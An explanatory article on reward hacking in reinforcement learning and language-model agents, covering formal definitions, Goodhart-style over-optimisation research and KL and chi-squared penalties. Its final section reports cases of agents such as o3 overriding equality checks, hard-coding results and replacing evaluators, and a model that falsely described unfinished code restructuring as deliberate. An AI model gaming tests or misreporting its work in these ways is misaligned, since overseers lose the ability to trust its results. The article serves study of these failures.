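# Reward Hacking, Certainty Amplification and Panic-Driven Optimisation in Autonomous Systems

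## The three failures and the reinforcement learning behind them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Such agents can go wrong in several ways. One is reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score in a way that fails to achieve what its designers wanted or works against it. Another is certainty amplification, where the agent's confidence or its predictions of success rise without new supporting evidence. A third is panic-driven optimisation, where the agent's choices get worse because it registers a threat, a deadline or imminent failure.

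A cleaning robot can illustrate all three failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate accidents in machine learning. In one case, the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans, so it makes messes on purpose. It tips over a bin, sweeps up, and tips the bin over again.

The robot now also has a battery and a charging dock. One evening it can reach the far wing by a corridor it has driven hundreds of times or by a passage behind the print room that it has never entered. Its prediction for the passage happens to be higher, so it takes the passage and jams on a cable. On another evening the low-battery warning sounds with twenty minutes of charge left. Finishing the room and driving back to the dock would take seven minutes, but the robot immediately leaves the room unfinished and heads straight for the dock, driving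 off a step that it had always steered around.

### States, rewards and returns

Engineers describe the robot's task as a loop. The robot's *state* at each moment consists of its position, its battery level and the messes its camera detects. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or running the brush. The world then moves to a new state, and a program returns a single number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a simple table or a neural network that outputs a probability for every action. Training consists of changing the policy.

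The reward is meant to capture what the designers want, but it rarely captures all of it. Amodei and colleagues suggest a fuller measure for the office-cleaning robot, which is how happy the user would be with the result after examining it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can make that judgment after every pass of the brush, so training has to use a signal that is easier to measure, such as whether the camera detects dirt. The measure of what the designers want is the *true reward*, and the measurable signal that training uses in its place is the *proxy reward*.

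An agent that cared only about the next reward would never drive to another room, because driving pays nothing. What it maximises instead is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t, each r is a reward, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose to set how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its full value; at 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

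Suppose the robot earns one point per mess and γ is 0.9. It cleans the mess in front of it, drives to the next room, and cleans another. The rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the return is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 1.81. If the office then stays clean, that is the whole return. But if the robot spends the rest of a very long night tipping over the bin and sweeping up the contents, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Those later points add about 3.45 after discounting, for a return of roughly 5.26. The formula doesn't distinguish between messes the robot found and messes it made, so the bin-tipping policy is better by the measure that training uses.

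The agent cannot know its return in advance, so it works from a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. People new to the field often confuse this estimate with the reward itself, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among the practical pitfalls of the classical methods. The reward is a number the agent has already received, whether or not it measures the right thing, while the value estimate is a forecast that can be badly wrong even when every reward so far was correct.

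### Learning a guess from a guess

The straightforward way to estimate the value of each state is to wait until the robot finishes its evening. A person or program then adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state and moves that state's estimate towards the total. These estimates are right on average, but they are slow to arrive, and they are noisy because so much can happen in an evening.

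The common alternative is *bootstrapping*, which means updating one value estimate from another instead of from observed outcomes alone. After each step, the robot adds the reward it received to its discounted prediction for the state it has just reached, and treats the sum as if it were the outcome. This lets it learn at every step without waiting for the evening to end. When the predictions are roughly right, the robot needs much less experience to learn.

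The print-room passage shows how an untested estimate can spread. Suppose the robot drives from the hall to the junction where the two routes part. There it has an estimate of 6 for the familiar corridor, which is about right after hundreds of trips, and 8 for the passage, which no trip supports. The 8 may come from a neural network that has generalised from other passages, or from the network's initial values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the highest estimate at the next state, which here is the 8. The drive to the junction earned no reward, so the target for the hall is 0 + (0.9 × 8) = 7.2. If the hall's old estimate was 5.4, the value the corridor justifies, and the algorithm moves it a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 5.58. The hall's estimate has risen although the robot has learnt nothing about the passage. The next time the robot enters the hall from the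 lobby, the lobby's estimate will rise a little too.

Bista discusses this problem under the heading "Errors can bootstrap into future errors". Experience often corrects the error: the robot tries the passage, jams on the cable, and lowers its estimate from 8. But this requires the robot to try the passage and survive. A plain value estimate also does not include a record of where it came from. The 6 is based on hundreds of trips and the 8 on none, but an agent that picks the larger number cannot take that into account.

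### How language models learn from reward

Language models fit into the same loop. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy is the model itself, which outputs a probability for every possible token. Reward often arrives only once, at the end of an answer or a task. Most of the training methods are *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly by raising the probability of tokens in answers that scored well and lowering the probability of tokens in other answers.

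For matters such as tone or helpfulness, no program can compute the score from scratch, so developers begin with people. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The usual training rule ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

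P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 1 point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%, and at 3 points higher it is about 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting version, in part because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared.

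Mathematics and programming tasks can also use a *verifiable reward*, a training reward computed by an automatic check. The check tests whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the program passes its unit tests (small automatic trials of whether code gives the right output). In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below, and the update pushes the probability of each attempt up or down in proportion to that difference.

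Both kinds of reward are proxies. A reward model stands in for the people who made the comparisons, and those people may have preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A unit test is much more reliable, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to write down, so a program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs will pass.

The recipe with eight attempts also changes where certainty amplification could occur. It compares finished attempts, so it needs no learned value estimate and has no bootstrapped number that could be inflated. Any confidence the model has must be measured from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or from what it writes about how sure it is. A mechanism that explains an overrated passage in a robot's map therefore does not necessarily explain an overconfident chatbot, even though both systems learnt from reward.

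### Where each failure sits in the loop

The robot that tips over bins may have accurate value estimates and the best available policy for the reward it receives. Because that reward is the wrong target, more training will only make the robot tip over bins faster.

In the example of the passage behind the print room, the target is fine, since the robot would get no reward for jamming on a cable. The error is in a belief, the robot's estimate of 8. If that number were corrected, the robot would take the corridor without any change to its reward.

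The low-battery case is harder to classify. The reward may count damage properly, the map may mark the step, and the robot's own estimates may rank "finish the room, then dock" highest, yet the robot does something worse while the warning sounds. This can happen because many agents keep the policy and the value estimates in separate networks, which can disagree, and because an agent that plans ahead may cut its search short when time seems to be running out. In such cases, the robot has become worse at choosing actions. A change of plan alone does not prove this, since the robot should abandon the room if it has only four minutes of charge left.

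Amodei and colleagues also sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In their first group, which includes reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. Another group covers objectives that are right but take too many resources to consult often. In the last, the objective is right and would produce good behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs, but the system decides badly because its data are poor or its model is too simple. The overrated passage belongs in that last group. A robot that chooses worse under an alarm does not clearly fit any group. The closest match is what they call distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those of training. If warnings were rare in training, the robot has had little practice with them. That probably accounts for some cases of apparent panic, and it means that bad beliefs and bad choices are harder to distinguish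 from each other than from a bad objective.

### The status of the names

"Reward hacking" is an established term with a large literature. "Certainty amplification" and "panic-driven optimisation" are descriptive labels that no author seems to have used as technical terms for these effects, so readers looking for the research have to search for other terms.

The main terms related to certainty amplification are *overestimation*, which in reinforcement learning means value estimates that are systematically too high, and *miscalibration*. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is miscalibrated. Both terms can apply to a model that is equally overconfident from start to finish. *Certainty amplification* means that confidence also rises over time in a way that new evidence does not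 justify.

Some terms similar to "certainty amplification" mean other things. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, study "epistemic miscalibration", a mismatch between how assertively a model writes and how certain it is internally, rather than between its confidence and its accuracy. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) concerns "certainty distortion", a change in how certain someone else's statement sounds after a language model rewrites it, and uses "confidence amplification" for wording that becomes more certain.

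Panic-driven optimisation overlaps with *risk-seeking near ruin*, the tendency to gamble when the safe course leads to certain loss. Such gambling can be sensible. If the robot has four minutes of charge and the known route to the dock takes five, an untested shortcut with a one-in-ten chance of working is the best option it has. The label should apply only when a system chooses a worse option than it had to.

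The closest wording to "panic-driven optimisation" comes from Pihlakas (2025), who asks in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* whether a language model would agree to erase its own short-term memory to recover from a "runaway/panic mode". He is referring to models that should balance several resources but start to maximise a single one instead. He suspects that stress makes this switch more likely, and proposes to test that in the document, which is a research plan.

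*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) introduced the term "Agentic Pressure" for the tension that arises when an agent can no longer complete its task within the rules. In a follow-up, *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) describe it as the work still required divided by the resources left, multiplied by the urgency from the user. They insist that this pressure is a property of the agent's decision context and not a psychological state, although one term in their equations is called "Anxiety of Failure".

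Jiang and colleagues' account also raises a doubt about the label "panic-driven optimisation". In their model, the agent weighs the chance of failing, scaled up by the pressure, against a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. Once the pressure is high enough, breaking the rule becomes the best option under those weights, which they call "a mathematically optimal adaptation". If they are right, an agent that cuts corners near a deadline may be choosing as well as it ever did, and the fault would lie in the weights its designers set. They offer the equations as conceptual abstractions, not for computation, so the model cannot settle whether a given agent is choosing badly or choosing well under the wrong weights.

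## What counts as reward hacking, and why stronger optimisation makes it worse

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, but the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

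DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it has something to learn from before it first reaches the goal. The reward for targets made circling the best policy available, so the agent had correctly learnt the task that the reward defined. *Potential-based* shaping rewards avoid this by taking back the bonus whenever the agent gives up the progress that earned it, so a boat going round in circles would gain nothing from them.

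### Comparing two policies under two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

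A pair of true and proxy rewards is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and *unhackable* if no such change exists. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies equal returns when their true returns differ, but it never ranks them in the opposite order to the true reward.

For the boat, we set the average human score at 100 and the true reward at 1 for finishing the race and 0 for not finishing. A policy that drives the course like a person gets a proxy return of 100 and a true return of 1. Switching to the circling policy raises the proxy return to 120 but lowers the true return to 0, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

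It is hard to tell in advance which simplifications of a reward are safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). The proxy is hackable because the robot prefers the option that is worse for the owner. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this can't happen, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts.

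Small details can also determine whether rough weights are safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the owner's proxy values each at 1, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) over the kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3).

### Why almost no proxy is unhackable

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. Suppose it rolls a die each evening, cleaning nothing on a six and the whole house otherwise. Its average true return is 2.5 (five-sixths of 3), and its average proxy return is about 1.67 (five-sixths of 2). Cleaning just the attic and bedroom every evening earns 2 by both measures. A robot that switches from the die to this fixed routine therefore raises its proxy return from 1.67 to 2 but lowers its true return from 2.5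 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second case, but the result in the text allows both.

The proof is easiest for an agent that can roll a die at the start and stick with the outcome. Suppose the agent plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Both returns rise linearly with λ, so any other policy has the same proxy return as some mixture and the same true return as some mixture. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In the example, the fixed routine matches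 the mixture with λ = 1 on the proxy and λ = 2/3 on the true reward, so the halfway mixture has λ = 5/6. In an unhackable pair, each policy must therefore have the same λ under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

An agent that chooses each action from its current state alone cannot remember an earlier die roll, so for such agents the proof uses geometry. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy visits it (with later visits counting for less). Each reward can therefore be pictured as a tilted plane above the space of possible visit counts. If two planes tilt in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. The argument needs only enough room to step in any direction, so it still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to optimal by the proxy, or only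 policies that are nearly free of randomness. It can fail if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for every such list with at least two really different policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists, though a designer would still have to find it.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the boat discovers a legal gap between two islands that halves its lap time. This isn't hacking, even though nobody expected it, because the true return rises with the score. That judgement depends on someone having decided what the true reward is. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated animal called Half-Cheetah that learnt to cartwheel, and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel was a success until the simulator failed if the designers wanted speed by any means, but a hack from the start if they wanted a model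 of running.

Honest mistakes mostly fall outside the definition. When the office robot jams on a cable, its proxy return and true return both fall. But some mistakes are rewarded. A robot might push dust under a rug simply because its brush is badly angled, and it would be rewarded because the camera image shows a clean floor. Training would then make the robot do it more often. This counts as hacking because the definition has no condition about motive. That seems right to me for engineering purposes, since a definition requiring intent would probably exclude the boat as well.

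Reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward, also counts as reward hacking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. If the agent loosens the limits, it is *reward gaming*. Outages do fall and the count is accurate, but the grid is now in danger. If the agent rewrites the simulator so that its code passes, it is tampering. Both actions raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

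Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the agent's state included the effects of tampering. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a toy world that falls close to that line. A robot has to water tomatoes, but it also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The robot changes what the sensor receives without altering the sensor itself. The distinction between gaming and tampering still matters for fixing reward hacking, because a better reward formula does not help if the agent can overwrite the result.

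An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose the boat earns reward only for finishing, but every training course has its finish line in the east. The boat may learn to head east, and then fail on a course that ends in the west. This is not reward hacking, because the proxy and the true reward are identical and so cannot rank two policies in opposite orders. Someone watching the boat go the wrong way could not tell which failure had occurred, but the score would help, because the boat in the lagoon scores highly and the boat that heads east on the new course earns nothing.

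### Hacking relative to a base policy

If almost every proxy is hackable, an engineer learns little by finding out that a particular one is. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". The definition counts behaviour that no training run would find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change and receiving no reward for it. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

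Laidlaw and colleagues add that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. An agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward would do terribly, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. They note that designers choose a proxy because it follows the goal within the range of behaviour the designers have in mind. Their definition represents this behaviour by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

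A reward then counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true], with r > 0

Here σ is the standard deviation and r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

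One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive like humans, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when they optimise average speed, they block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a language model trained on a reward model, and in the tomato world. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's level.

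This definition rules out far fewer proxies, but its result depends on the choice of base policy. If the base is a human driver who finishes the race, the boat circling in the lagoon is hacking. If the base is an untrained boat that never finishes, circling is no worse, so it doesn't count as hacking. Nor would a coding agent count as hacking if it cheated on a third of its tasks but did enough honest work on the rest to beat its base policy. Skalse and colleagues' test is better for checking whether a proxy could ever mislead, while Laidlaw and colleagues' test is better for checking whether training has left the designer worse off.

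### From more optimisation to more hacking

Neither definition implies that training an agent harder must make things worse. That claim needs an argument with several premises:

1. The proxy and the true reward disagree about some policies that the agent could adopt.
2. They agree best on behaviour similar to what the designers had in mind, or had data about, when they made the proxy.
3. Stronger optimisation takes the agent further from that behaviour.
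4. Far enough away, additional proxy reward comes mainly from the proxy's errors, and the agent gives up true reward to get it.

If all four claims hold, then past some point more optimisation lowers the true return. The theorem about stochastic policies makes it close to certain that the proxy and the true reward disagree. Their agreement on familiar behaviour follows from how people build proxies. The policy also tends to move further from its starting point during training, but the claim about errors can fail.

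*Goodhart's law* is the usual name for the general idea: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses these variants to explain what happens when a language model optimises a reward model's score.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the true quality plus random noise. Picking the answer with the highest score then partly means picking the luckiest one. If quality and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

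s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. The result is always disappointing, but a higher score is still better. Noise of this kind cannot make the true reward fall.

In the *causal* variant, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

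The *extremal* variant can turn gains into losses. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, which perhaps contained few answers over a page. An optimised model might then write five pages, a length at which that relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this variant accounts for most of the decline they measured. In the *adversarial* variant, the agent actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Marklund and colleagues note that coding agents have since modified unit tests to raise their scores.

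### The over-optimisation curve

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues needed a true reward that was easy to check, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, which they used to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout.

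They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting version with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the new policy's distribution over answers and Q is the starting policy's. The result is in nats. If a model once gave a certain answer one time in a thousand and now always gives it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

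The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly: about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a measures how fast the true reward rises at first and b how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

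With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, moving from d = 0 to d = 1 adds 0.9 to the true reward, while moving from 4 to 5 adds only 0.1. The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls by 0.1 in the next step and by 0.9 between 9 and 10, where it returns to zero. The policy is then no better than the one it started from, although its proxy score may have risen throughout.

With these values, best-of-n would never reach the peak in practice, because d = 5 takes about 200 billion answers per question. With a worse proxy, the peak comes much sooner. If b is 0.2, it comes at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 answers, and the true reward there is only 1.25. In the experiments, b shrank steadily as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the true reward started to fall.

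For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(a − b·log d), which falls more gently after its peak. By this formula, the reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice its peak distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also produces much more divergence for the same improvement, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

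A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is evidence against the simple claim that a more capable model always hacks more, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and neither model was strong enough to manipulate the proxy. Their gold model also leaves out the error that arises when human judges' choices differ from what they really want.

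The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The paper measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in true reward and may have made it worse, so padding cannot be the whole explanation.

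### When a limit on divergence helps

RLHF usually discourages a policy from moving away from its starting version with a *KL penalty*, which measures the distance in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, and that it didn't measurably improve the true reward at any given distance. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

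Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². If a policy behaves normally except that it picks an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.00015 nats. With more extreme errors, the policy can get the same increase by picking such answers less often, and the penalty is smaller. A policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward while staying almost identical to its starting version and no more useful.

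Errors are *light-tailed* if, for example, their chance of exceeding t falls off exponentially, as e^−t. An answer with an error of a million is then so improbable that the same trick takes about 10 nats, and choosing an even larger error does not reduce that figure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without bound. In that case the fourth premise is false, and more optimisation keeps helping.

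Their tests suggest that actual reward models are closer to the safe case. They had two open reward models score tens of thousands of texts, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have needed 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise the average reward by only about 0.026. But errors in practice probably depend on quality, so the guarantee no longer holds. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured shows that light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation.

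Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty also measures the wrong distance, because it compares the two policies' choices in each state, and small differences in choice can add up. In their insulin simulation, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks similar to it at every step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, and replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which rises much more steeply when a policy does things the base policy almost never did.

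This lets them prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.25 when the chi-squared divergence is 9. At a divergence of 16, the bound drops to −0.5, so the designer can no longer be sure of any gain. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

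| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

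Any penalty was far better than none, but with the usual penalty the insulin and pandemic policies did no better than their base policies. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing choices is equivalent to comparing visits, so the last column's advantage there comes only from chi-squared. Whether the penalty compares choices or visits should matter more for agents that take many steps. Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a designer who cannot see the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

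How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much the developers know about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. The reason for the log M is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The agent has no information about any others, so at best it finds the best of those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M. Developers could then double the divergence limit, but the greatest possible gain would rise by only about 41%.

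Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That part explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxies, a curve in log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

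Their proof also helps explain the source of over-optimisation. It uses an ideal proxy that scores every answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so any answer the data do not cover is scored as average quality. Optimising that proxy never lowers the expected true reward. An agent can over-optimise only when the reward model scores some answers higher than its evidence justifies.

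Marklund and colleagues ask how bad the results of very strong optimisation could get. They point out that most recorded reward hacks, like the boat in the lagoon, did little harm, but argue that an agent with enough skill and a fixed reward for outcomes would tend to do catastrophically badly, meaning worse than an agent acting at random. Random actions rarely wreck a power grid, for example, because wrecking one takes competence. They also prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy combined with some limited level of optimisation beats the best an agent could do with no information.

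The case for catastrophe depends on how much information a safe reward would need. Marklund and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum, which grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. Suppose the chance of bringing about any given outcome is at most one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated reward would score about 0.01. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. The researchers reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome could take terabytes to describe and that the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another or, in a second version, reveals something only about similar outcomes in the same group. If human preferences follow broader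 patterns that a model can learn, a safe reward could need much less information than they suppose.

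## Reward hacking in language models and agents

The boat in CoastRunners could only steer, so it could not reach the program that counted its points. Coding and research agents are language models that need much broader access to do their jobs. They can open files, run programs and sometimes browse the internet. But the tests, the scoring program and the task's files are often on the same computer. The scorer may also have to run the agent's submitted code, which can then act during scoring.

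METR is a research organisation that tests AI models on long technical tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the routine's output with the correct answer. o3 skipped the calculation and returned an object that redefined the test for equality, so the comparison always succeeded.

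### Four ways to cheat

An agent can *hard-code* an answer, which means writing it into the program in place of the steps that should produce it. Another of METR's tasks asked for a faster version of a script that trains a model. o3 worked out the result beforehand and stored it, so the script had very little left to do when the timer ran. This is reward gaming, because the scorer still worked as designed.

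An agent that edits the tests or the scorer is tampering. In a task based on programming contests, o3 replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that reported success for every program. It then submitted trivial programs and scored 100% accuracy.

An agent usually can't edit a reward model, but training can still teach it what the reward model scores highly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where a reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that didn't. Models trained on those scores learnt to mention creatures, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. Flattery can arise in the same way. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer the ones that agreed with them, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the language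 model will learn to agree.

The remaining method is to claim success falsely, which works best when nobody can check the result automatically. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research collected examples from his own work. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. The tests passed because they were testing the old code, and in its summary the model presented the leftover functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

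Greenblatt often had a second model review the work, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer too. Reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. He also found that review scores could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated looked better despite achieving less.

### How often o3 cheated

METR measured o3's cheating on two sets of tasks. RE-Bench contains difficult problems in AI research, many with no upper limit on the score. HCAST is a much larger set of technical tasks, many of them pass or fail. The figures come from an early version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the version OpenAI released.

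| Task | Runs with a hack | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a graphics-processor routine | 6 | 24 | 25.0% |
| Build a system for programming contests | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| Speed up a model-training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| **All of RE-Bench** | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| Hide data in a list of numbers | 6 | 18 | 33.3% |
| Recover files | 2 | 6 | 33.3% |
| **All of HCAST** | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

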